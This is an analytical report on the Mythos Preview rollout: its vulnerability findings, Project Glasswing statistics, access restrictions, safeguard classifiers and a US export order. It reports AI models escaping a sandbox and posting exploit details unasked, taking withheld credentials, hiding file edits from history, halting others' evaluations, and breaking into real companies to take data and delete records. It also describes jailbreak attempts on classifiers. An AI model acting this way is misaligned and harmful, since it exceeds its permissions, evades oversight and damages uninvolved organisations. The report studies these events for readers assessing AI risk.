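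Many people replied that curl was an unfair test because it is small and among the most heavily checked programs in the world. Stenberg (2026) answered in *curl up 2026 summary* that curl's condition came from decades of work and that curl still had security problems.

He was right that there was more to find. Of the 18 vulnerabilities curl disclosed in early summer, AISLE found six and Mythos Preview found one, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*. The project had confirmed about 30 vulnerabilities in 2026 by late May and 81 by November. Some of the later ones may have been introduced after Mythos Preview scanned the code, but many were probably already there. Curl's good condition therefore cannot fully explain why Mythos Preview found so few.

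The limited search may explain more of it. The report describes copies of the model reading files in parallel, then a check of each suspected flaw against the source code. Mozilla's system also ran test cases, and Anthropic had run the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times. If a single scan has a 5% chance of catching any given flaw, it will catch about one of 18 flaws on average, and further scans will catch more. AISLE had been working on curl for months, so its six findings do not show that its system would find more in a single scan.

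### When a bug counts as a vulnerability

Anthropic later gave curl a bigger scan through OSS Scanner, a service for open-source projects. Anthropic does not appear to say which model it uses. In early November it reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, rating one as medium and the rest as low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, set out the team's verdicts:

| The curl team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
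| Vulnerability, all rated low | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 findings, or 91%, identified a real fault, while only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standards. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities much too readily, and noted that his team had recently raised its own threshold for doing so.

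This helps explain why maintainers may be unimpressed by the 94% confirmation rate from outside firms, which counts bugs that nobody intends to fix. But the curl result can't be generalized to the whole programme, because Anthropic had rated nearly all of these findings as low.

Mozilla's count of 271 security bugs and Stenberg's count of one are also hard to compare because the projects use different standards. Mozilla counts a memory error as a security bug if it causes a suspicious crash. The curl team increasingly rejects flaws that depend on combinations of options no real program would use. Firefox is also a much larger program, and it routinely has to run hostile code from web pages.

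### Project Glasswing's progress reports

Anthropic had promised a public report on Project Glasswing within 90 days, and it published its first update on 22 May, after 45 days. By then about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they considered high or critical in severity, and most had found hundreds each. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

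The update gave few figures for individual companies:

- Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the rate of false positives better than that of human testers.
- Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual in its latest release.
- Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.
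- Microsoft expected its number of new patches to keep growing for some time.

These reports are consistent with Mozilla's experience, and they come from companies that know their own code. But Anthropic chose the examples, and outsiders could not examine the 10,000 flaws. The examples also do not isolate the effect of Mythos Preview. Palo Alto Networks, for instance, was using other advanced models too, so its extra patches were not all due to Mythos Preview.

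Anthropic said it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview estimated that 6,202 of its findings were of high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be high or critical. Anthropic calculated that, at that rate, the 6,202 findings would include nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity.

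Developers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The next table covers flaws of every severity, using Anthropic's first dashboard figures, its May update and its November dashboard.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
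| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The top row is a poor measure of success, because it counts every suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. The November figures also cover all Claude models. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws straight to maintainers without an outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier pointed to the small number of repairs. He wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had offered three explanations: most maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before disclosure, some had made repairs without announcing them, and the rest were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

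The first explanation was reasonable in May but not by November. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 reports would still have had no recorded patch more than five months later. Some were probably duplicates or reports that Anthropic withdrew. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that in November the company stopped counting many reports after finding that they duplicated others. The overload is real, but Schneier's complaint about the data is also valid.

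Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck found similar problems when he compared Anthropic's figures around the start of September. Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws on its dashboard, but Garrity could find only 202 marked as fixed in its public ledger. He also found 18 flaws that developers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. These discrepancies make the programme's progress harder to verify, but they do not mean that the bugs were invented.

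Companies fixing their own code moved faster. Anthropic reported that customers had used Opus 4.7, a less capable model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. This suggests that vulnerabilities are fixed much sooner when whoever receives the report has the staff and authority to change the code. It also supports what the security investor Phil Venables told Axios, that companies without Mythos Preview could run an ordinary model on their code and still find "a ton of vulnerabilities".

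### The burden on maintainers

In late May, curl's small team was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The reports were also much better than before, so the team could not simply dismiss them. Stenberg was spending nearly all his working days on them and thought he might soon have to cut his hours.

Most of this work had little to do with Mythos Preview. Outside researchers were using many AI tools, which supports Stenberg's view that the change was broader than one model. The vulnerabilities were also mostly minor. As of late May, curl had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023.

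On 26 October the project began handling low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, hoping that more people would help. Stenberg conceded that this would give attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users received the fix. So even accurate reports can make users somewhat less safe if they arrive faster than a project can deal with them.

### The Reuters analysis

Six weeks after the announcement, a Reuters analysis concluded that early fears of a surge in hacking looked overstated (*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, Insurance Journal, 20 May 2026). Isaac Evans, the head of Semgrep, called Mythos Preview "a real technical advance" but thought the public response went beyond what anyone knew about how the model's abilities would work in practice. He also saw a large communication gap between practitioners and policymakers.

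An experienced vulnerability researcher with early access told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The researcher said Mythos Preview could find more bugs than earlier models, with less careful instructions. That matters more for an attacker who doesn't know how to write careful instructions than for an expert, for whom the improvement seems modest.

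Anthony Grieco, chief security officer of Cisco, a launch partner, was more enthusiastic. He said the model could scan large amounts of code much faster and help experienced staff reduce false positives. But he said an organisation needed enough computing power and a good scaffold, and compared an unprepared user to a cyclist in a Formula One car.

These people were well placed to judge the model, but the six weeks without a catastrophe were weak evidence for their view, because Mythos Preview was still restricted to approved organisations and Anthropic had warned mainly about what would happen once such abilities spread. The article also reported that on 11 May Google announced it had detected a major cybercrime group using AI to discover an unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a large scale. Google described this as the first such case.

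### Exploited flaws since April

The number of known serious flaws has clearly risen. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high or critical CVEs from notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before the announcement. The figure counts disclosures by software makers and researchers, so it could rise because defenders were doing better.

Counts of exploited flaws are closer to a measure of harm. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 flaws with their first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That was about 15% more than the 432 reported for the same period of 2025 in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation*. Exploited flaws fell from 1.9% to 1.4% of all published CVEs, which implies that the total number of published flaws grew by roughly half.

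The rise in exploitation is hard to attribute to Mythos Preview because the announcement came more than halfway through the period and attacks were already increasing. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the general rate. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reported this under a headline saying that the threat level had not changed. But if the rate stays constant as more flaws are published, attackers will exploit more flaws overall.

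VulnCheck (2026) reported that Project Glasswing's findings had led to 126 published CVEs, one of which attackers had exploited. At the rate for CVEs in general, about two would have been exploited, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A more basic limitation is that these figures track what happens to flaws after defenders find them with AI, whereas Anthropic warned about attackers using AI to find their own. A criminal who does that has no reason to credit the model, so the resulting attack may appear in the count as an ordinary exploit.

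The intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) found that attacks using AI became more visible in the first half of 2026, but that most of the activity it saw added to existing methods rather than replacing them with fully autonomous operations. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that models could break into a real company, but no criminal was directing them.

Axios cited Verizon figures showing that about a quarter of attacks on companies with fewer than 1,000 employees involved an exploited vulnerability. This is some evidence against the idea that exploits hardly matter because attackers prefer phishing. The share is far higher than Marcus Hutchins's estimate from Expel's logs would suggest, though Verizon and Expel see different attacks and classify them differently. If a quarter of attacks already depend on exploits, making exploits easier to develop could do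 considerable damage even if phishing remains more common.

### Why the lack of a disaster settles little

The best available counts show no sign of the catastrophe Thomas Friedman feared, but Anthropic had withheld the model and companies had used the time to repair their software. Those precautions weaken the evidence, and a rough calculation shows by how much.

Suppose a real threat has a 50% chance of causing a disaster within eight months if everyone ignores it and a 10% chance if people take precautions, while an exaggerated threat has a 1% chance of being followed by a disaster in either case. Without precautions, eight months with no disaster is about twice as likely if the threat is exaggerated (99%) as if it is real (50%). With precautions, the figures are 99% and 90%, so the lack of a disaster is only weak evidence that the threat was exaggerated. The more effective the precautions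 are, the weaker that evidence becomes.

Repairs probably do not explain why open-source software as a whole avoided a disaster, because most of the flaws that Anthropic reported still had no recorded patch in November. Withholding the model is a more plausible explanation, since it kept a powerful tool from most attackers while the details of those flaws stayed private. The flaws may also have been dangerous, but criminals had easier ways to make money.

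If withholding Mythos Preview held attackers back, they should start exploiting more previously unknown flaws once they can get comparable models without strong safeguards. Wider access should make little difference if the danger was exaggerated or criminals have little use for such flaws. VulnCheck's counts stop at the end of June, three weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and before OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public, so they provide almost no evidence about the effect of wider access.

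## The sandbox-escape email and the mockery of it

In one of the most widely shared stories about Mythos Preview, the model escaped a closed environment during a pre-launch test and emailed an Anthropic researcher, who read the message while eating a sandwich in a park. Some people retold the story without mentioning that the model was following the test's instructions. Others mocked it as theatre.

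### What happened in the test

In the system card, Anthropic listed the incident among what it called reckless actions. A simulated user gave an earlier version of the model a secured sandbox computer and told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The computer was meant to reach only a few chosen online services. The model developed a "moderately sophisticated" multi-step exploit, gained broad access to the internet and sent the message. Without being asked, it then posted details of the exploit on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public.

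The detail about the sandwich comes from a footnote. According to another footnote, the sandbox was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights (the trained parameters). The model did not show that it could reach those weights, which it would need to operate independently of Anthropic, and it did not reach any of the company's internal systems. "Escape" here means that the model got from a restricted computer to the open internet, not that a copy of the model got out. This sandbox is unrelated to the browser sandbox that was missing from the Firefox test.

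Outside testers reported that an early version of the model found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox, but was "highly capable" of escaping through known flaws or configuration mistakes. Anthropic's account of the email does not specify which kind of weakness the model used, so it is poor evidence that the model could escape a well-built sandbox.

### How the story changed

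Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, described the incident on X, and *The Atlantic* repeated his account. The *Atlantic* passage quoted in NextDraft's *Modern Mythos* describes the model as having "broken out of the company's internal sandbox" but omits that it had been instructed to do so.

An account on the Chinese web portal NetEase went further, wrongly saying of the model, "No one told it to do this." It also claimed that the researchers had expected the model to stay in the sandbox.

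Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos* presented the park detail as a separate incident, in which someone asked the model to help plan an event and it emailed a real park's administration office to reserve space. Vellum also described the sandbox escape correctly, so its readers would have counted two incidents where Anthropic had reported one.

Other accounts were more careful. Futurism included the sandwich footnote and noted that the model had posted about its exploit without being asked. The blogger dadaam wrote in *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich* that the story had "kinda exploded on social media" and that people tended to exaggerate how serious it was.

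The model broke out because it was asked to, so the escape shows that it is able to, and only the posts are evidence of how it behaves when left to choose. Leaving out the instruction makes the escape look like a sign that the model might have aims its developer did not intend.

### The mockery

*The Anthropic scam?*, a post in the Substack newsletter theaicommons, joked that an AI had learned to send "a Sandwich‑Time Email and Call It a Jailbreak". It argued that the model had done "exactly what it was asked to do", and a little more, in an experiment designed to let it happen. It took the sandwich as a sign of how ordinary the event was, because a researcher who felt comfortable having lunch outdoors was not dealing with an emergency, and it dismissed the rest as "theatre".

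The author was right about the escape and the email, but the sandwich is a weak reason to doubt that the result was serious. Anthropic described the email as unexpected, so the researcher had gone to lunch before knowing that the model would succeed.

theaicommons also changed the story, in the opposite direction from NetEase. It wrote that the model had explicit instructions to find ways to demonstrate its success, which would make the public posts part of the job. Anthropic reported only the instructions to escape and to message the researcher, and called the posts "unasked-for".

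The sandwich detail was certainly good material for headlines, but Anthropic put it in the tenth footnote, on page 55 of the system card, an unlikely place for a publicity stunt. Bowman's post on X is better evidence that somebody at the company knew it was a good story, though that doesn't make the post part of a marketing plan.

*Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a blog post of 29 April, argued that readers should treat any report of a language model showing initiative, or trying to mislead or blackmail users, as they would treat a report of paranormal activity. Nearly all the coverage of either, it argued, would be "sensationalistic, anecdotal, and likely to collapse under scrutiny". NetEase's version of the story did collapse under scrutiny. But unlike paranormal reports, reports about a model can be tested by putting the model back in the same situation. Outsiders could not do this in April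 because they did not have the early version of the model.

Other critics described the whole announcement as theatre. On 10 April, the security practitioner cablepull (2026) told Anthropic and other AI laboratories in *Open Letter* that many people in the field were "tired of AI theater". The letter objected to talk of existential threats and to giving the largest companies access first, and called for real outside scrutiny. Marcus summarised the pattern he saw as "Scare, hype, release." These complaints do not depend on the email the researcher received.

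### The unrequested posts

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems cause harm or nearly do. Its entry *Incident 1613* (2026) covers only the model's publication of the exploit details. It expressly excludes the escape and the email because the model had been instructed to do both. The editors therefore accepted the mockers' main point but still considered the publication worth recording. They created the entry on 30 July, almost four months after the announcement. They based it on the system card and two news articles, so it classifies the event but does not independently confirm that it happened.

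The distinction is sensible. Suppose a company hires someone to test its security by breaking into the office and phoning from inside. If the tester also posts the route on a few public noticeboards, the company can reasonably complain, even though it asked for the break-in. In Anthropic's case the damage was probably small, since the websites were obscure and the database lists no later misuse. The worry is that a model with more sensitive information might expose it just as carelessly.

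The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* made a broader version of this argument. It urged policymakers to consider what a very capable model will do by itself when it has a hard goal, some freedom and "imperfectly enforced constraints", as well as what a criminal might ask it to do.

The system card contains better evidence for that concern than the email. Anthropic had seen a few dozen significant incidents while its own staff were using the model, nearly all of them with earlier versions. Several had nothing to do with a request to escape:

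- An employee wanted some code-related material for internal use, and the model posted it on a public web page against the employee's wishes.
- A researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation. It stopped every similar evaluation that anyone at the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful.
- In several cases, the model obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it.
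- After finding a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, the model made sure that the changes would not appear in the files' history.

These incidents are less dramatic, but nobody can answer them by pointing out that the model did as it was told. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been using unacceptable means to finish its tasks and had no hidden goal of its own. The company said it had not seen such severe behaviour from the final version, though it did not think the tendency had completely gone.

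Anthropic also said that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that best followed its developer's intentions, but that it probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment of any of its models. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous climbs. Both claims can be true if, for example, a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does five times as much damage each time, which makes the expected damage two and a half times as great.

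### What one story from a developer can establish

Anthropic's account of the email does not include the number of attempts, the exact wording of the instruction or a comparison with another model. A single success shows that an escape is possible but not how often it happens, and Opus 4.6 might have done the same thing in that sandbox.

The email was also selected from tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts that Anthropic's staff and tools generated for this part of the system card. If it was the most striking result in 100,000 sessions, the behaviour could be extremely rare. That would reassure a single user more than the company, because at that rate a service with a million sessions a day would see something like it about ten times daily.

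*Against Credulous AI Hype* criticised the podcaster Rob Wiblin for not considering that Anthropic might be publishing claims about the model, but not the model itself, to build excitement before selling shares. This suspicion fits some parts of the story better than others. The escape makes the model look powerful, which could help sell it. But the unrequested posts make Anthropic's control over the model look poor, and the company also admitted that it had not understood the risk from these early versions when it first let its staff use them. Anthropic might gain from such candour because it promotes itself as the responsible AI company, but if it had made up the story, it would probably have made its own judgement look better.

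Outsiders could not confirm the story the way maintainers could confirm a bug, because the incident affected only Anthropic. A reader in April could reasonably believe that the test went roughly as described and still conclude very little from it about the danger to anyone else.

### The break-ins disclosed in July

In July, two companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models had used a zero-day vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment and had then entered Hugging Face's systems. Sam Altman, who had accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing three months earlier, announced "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

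Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. In each case, the model was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge built by the same outside company. The instructions stated the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

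| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
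| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's systems | Concluded that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

These cases are hard to dismiss as theatre because the models entered the systems of real organisations that had not agreed to take part. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations it identified in July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry-wide pattern, but that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". The January case came before the Mythos announcement, so a Claude model had already broken into real systems, without Anthropic's knowledge,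 when critics were mocking the sandwich email.

ThePrimeagen, a programmer who makes videos about software, still joked that the two companies were like siblings, with one announcing a dangerous incident and the other immediately announcing a worse one. According to *Anthropic's CTF evals accidentally hacked three real companies*, a summary of his video, he also thought the failure to contain the models was mundane. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison (2026), made a similar point about OpenAI's case. He believed an open-weight model from 2025, with a suitable scaffold, could have done the same in most networks, and that people were surprised only because they assumed "OpenAI has sounder sandboxes".

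Anthropic's cases partly support Ptacek's view, because the models got in through weak passwords and other basic failings. None of the four models was Mythos Preview, and two came from Anthropic's less powerful Opus line. The break-ins therefore do little to support the claim that Mythos Preview was exceptional. But if Ptacek is right, the danger is more widespread than Anthropic suggested in April.

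The July cases bear more directly on the system card's list of reckless actions. Anthropic at first described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks and had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

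Anthropic described this as a more severe form of behaviour it had already seen in Mythos Preview, which is a reason to take the April incidents more seriously than the mockery did. The correction is also a reason to be wary of a developer's first account of its own model, although in this case that account had made the model look less worrying, not more. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's employees. This is much closer to the outside scrutiny that cablepull had demanded in April.

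## Anthropic's defence of withholding the model, and how the restriction ended

In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations while outsiders were still arguing about how good it was. In June it sold a successor to the public with the hacking capabilities blocked, and in October it let individual security workers apply for a version with fewer blocks. Some critics thought the restriction was unfair to smaller defenders, and others took the end of the restriction as proof that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

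### The case for a head start

Carlini and colleagues based their argument partly on the history of fuzzers. When large-scale fuzzing began, people worried that attackers would use it to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzing also became a routine part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to favour defenders in the same way in the long run, because developers can use them to fix bugs before releasing new code.

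They were less confident about the transition. Software already in use contains many old flaws, and attackers might benefit first if AI companies released their models carelessly. Anthropic also could not easily sell only the model's defensive ability, because the same improvements made it better at both repairing and exploiting flaws.

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It therefore wanted the owners of important software to start repairs early, while it tested its own safeguards on a less dangerous model.

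Defenders' head start lasts until attackers can freely use a model like Mythos Preview. OpenAI had nearly caught up with Anthropic by the end of June, but the head start continued because OpenAI also put safeguards on its public version.

The argument relies on the doubtful assumption that defenders would use the time to make repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 of 37,966 findings as marked fixed, with 15 of those fixes added since September. That comparison is too harsh, because Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of the findings. But most of the flaws it had reported also had no recorded repair.

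These figures cover open-source software, and companies working on their own code could move faster. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, but that figure does not show how many were fixed. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) conceded that the programme had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

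Slow repairs can support either withholding the model or releasing it. Releasing a model that can exploit flaws is more dangerous when more of them are unrepaired, but withholding it keeps it from people who could help with the repairs.

### Who was left out

Anthropic had a reasonable case for starting with large organisations. When a company fixes a flaw in a widely used program, every customer who installs the update is safer, including small businesses that have never used Mythos Preview. Anthropic applied this reasoning again on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

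This reasoning does not cover software that only one organisation uses, or a badly configured network. If a hospital wrote its own booking system, fixing other companies' software will not remove the flaws in the hospital's system.

The expansion brought the total to about 200 organisations. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 needed it, Anthropic had admitted about one in a thousand. It also declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not judge whether it had chosen well.

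Giving fewer organisations access lowers the chance that an attacker gets in through one of them. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use its account, the chance that at least one did so would be about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and almost 100% with 10,000. However, customers use the model through Anthropic or a cloud provider and do not receive a copy, so Anthropic can cut off an account that it catches misusing the model. An attacker with a hijacked account could therefore probably do much less damage than one with a stolen copy of the model.

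Saxe made a more general argument for wide access in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, written about the US government's action in June. Over a long career in security, he has found that the testers companies hire to break into their systems succeed alarmingly often. He argues that attackers already get in when they choose to, so more zero-days would not help them much. Defenders, meanwhile, have more known problems than time to fix them.

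Saxe hopes that a hundred AI agents might eventually support each human security engineer. He thinks that engineers at thousands of companies, academics and hobbyists will all need to experiment to make such agents reliable, and that they cannot do so with a locked-down model. He cites the disputes over encryption in the 1990s and over hacking tools such as Metasploit. In each case, he says, people feared that the technology would help attackers, but defenders gained more.

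Saxe also uses fuzzing as an example, so he and Carlini and colleagues draw on some of the same history, but they disagree about the transition. Saxe's main evidence that wide access would be safe is that AI had not yet caused a surge in successful attacks, but Mythos-class models without safeguards were not yet widely available. His argument that restriction harms defenders is stronger, because those without access lose the model's help whether or not attackers would have misused it.

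Adding partners could not answer the complaint that one company was choosing the winners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as "a new power center in cybersecurity". In April Anthropic had suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might be the best home for large security projects in the medium term. Such a body could have answered the complaint, but in October defenders were still applying to Anthropic.

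### Whether the model was too expensive to serve

Marc Andreessen asked in April whether Anthropic simply lacked the computing capacity to sell Mythos Preview to everyone. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* mentioned the same theory that month and called it speculation.

Mythos Preview was priced at five times as much as Anthropic's Opus models. Willison (2026) spent more than five hours with its public successor, Claude Fable 5, on its release day in June. He found it slow and expensive, and thought it might be the largest model any company had released, though Anthropic had not disclosed its size. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks, then charge for it separately until the company had enough capacity to include it again.

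That plan is evidence of limited capacity, but it also shows that Anthropic could have coped by charging more or limiting each customer's use, without refusing to sell the model.

The difference between Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day, is better evidence. According to Anthropic, they were the same underlying model, and both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic sold the version with safeguards to the public and offered the version with fewer safeguards only to approved organisations. A shortage of computing power cannot explain the difference in access, since the two versions presumably cost about the same to run.

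Anthropic also kept restricting access after the price fell. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 and $40, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost, but Anthropic still requires users to go through a verification programme.

Anthropic could still have been short of capacity in April, when it did not yet have a version with adequate safeguards to sell. A shortage then may have made withholding the model less costly, but it does not explain the later restrictions.

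### From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5

Anthropic had said in April that it would test its new safeguards on an Opus model, and it used Claude Opus 4.7. According to ITPro, it also toned down that model's cyber abilities while trying not to weaken its other abilities, having "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities".

Security workers blocked by the new safeguards could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which opened in mid-April. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked in the morning and getting approval that afternoon.

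Fable 5 followed on 9 June, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement. Its main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers. If they flag cybersecurity work, most kinds of biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic notifies the user. Anthropic made the classifiers strict enough to catch many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them.

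In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers. Anthropic separately paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden work. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic said that preventing every such jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. To help with this, it began keeping business customers' data from these models for 30 days, a change it later said carried "real costs for us with customers".

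Anthropic's statements in the week before the release are hard to reconcile. On 2 June it wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had "yet to develop". It said that, to its knowledge, the same was true of all other AI developers. On 9 June it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

Anthropic had been improving its safeguards for months and had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before the launch. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that on 2 June it was also promising Mythos-class models to all customers within weeks. It probably expected to finish the safeguards soon and was calling them unfinished in the meantime. But it had announced plans to become a public company the day before, which gave it a reason to decide they were ready.

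### Two readings of the June release

Marcus took the release as proof that Anthropic had oversold the danger. He wrote that it had "tacked some guardrails on" and that anyone could now use the model "for the right price". He also pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had leapt after the alarm in April, and that the release came as companies were starting to limit their spending on AI. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version.

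However, Anthropic had said in April that it meant to release such models once it had adequate safeguards. A public release would be expected whether Anthropic had been sincere or Marcus's theory was right, so the release alone is not evidence for either.

The form of the release fits Anthropic's account better. The classifiers sent hacking requests to Opus 4.8, so the public could not simply buy the ability that Anthropic had called dangerous. If Anthropic had invented the danger, it could have sold the full model and avoided annoying paying customers with false alarms. Marcus could reply that strict safeguards help maintain the story of a dangerous model, but they also limit what Anthropic can sell and annoy its customers.

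Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so the underlying ability was no less dangerous than in April. The case for releasing Fable 5 depended entirely on the safeguards. Three days after its release, the US government intervened over a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

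In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product offered to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases.

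The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Glasswing's launch partners. They had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could also write code demonstrating the same exploit.

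AISLE had made much the same argument against Anthropic in April. The argument is stronger here because the question was whether this jailbreak gave attackers anything new, rather than how much the model could do at its best. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, while it badly wanted the order lifted.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

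By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic said researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also agreed to give government officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, share information about serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. In a letter reported by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

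The government had first restored Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, which had fewer safeguards but went to known organisations. Fable 5 had strong safeguards but was open to almost anyone. Officials apparently cared more about who was using a model than about what it could do in trusted hands, which was also why Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview.

### Marketing, control and the government's intervention

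The order weakens the argument that the alarm was only marketing. It kept Anthropic's newest public model off the market for more than two weeks. The officials who issued it were not selling Anthropic's products, and they had access to government experts who could test the models.

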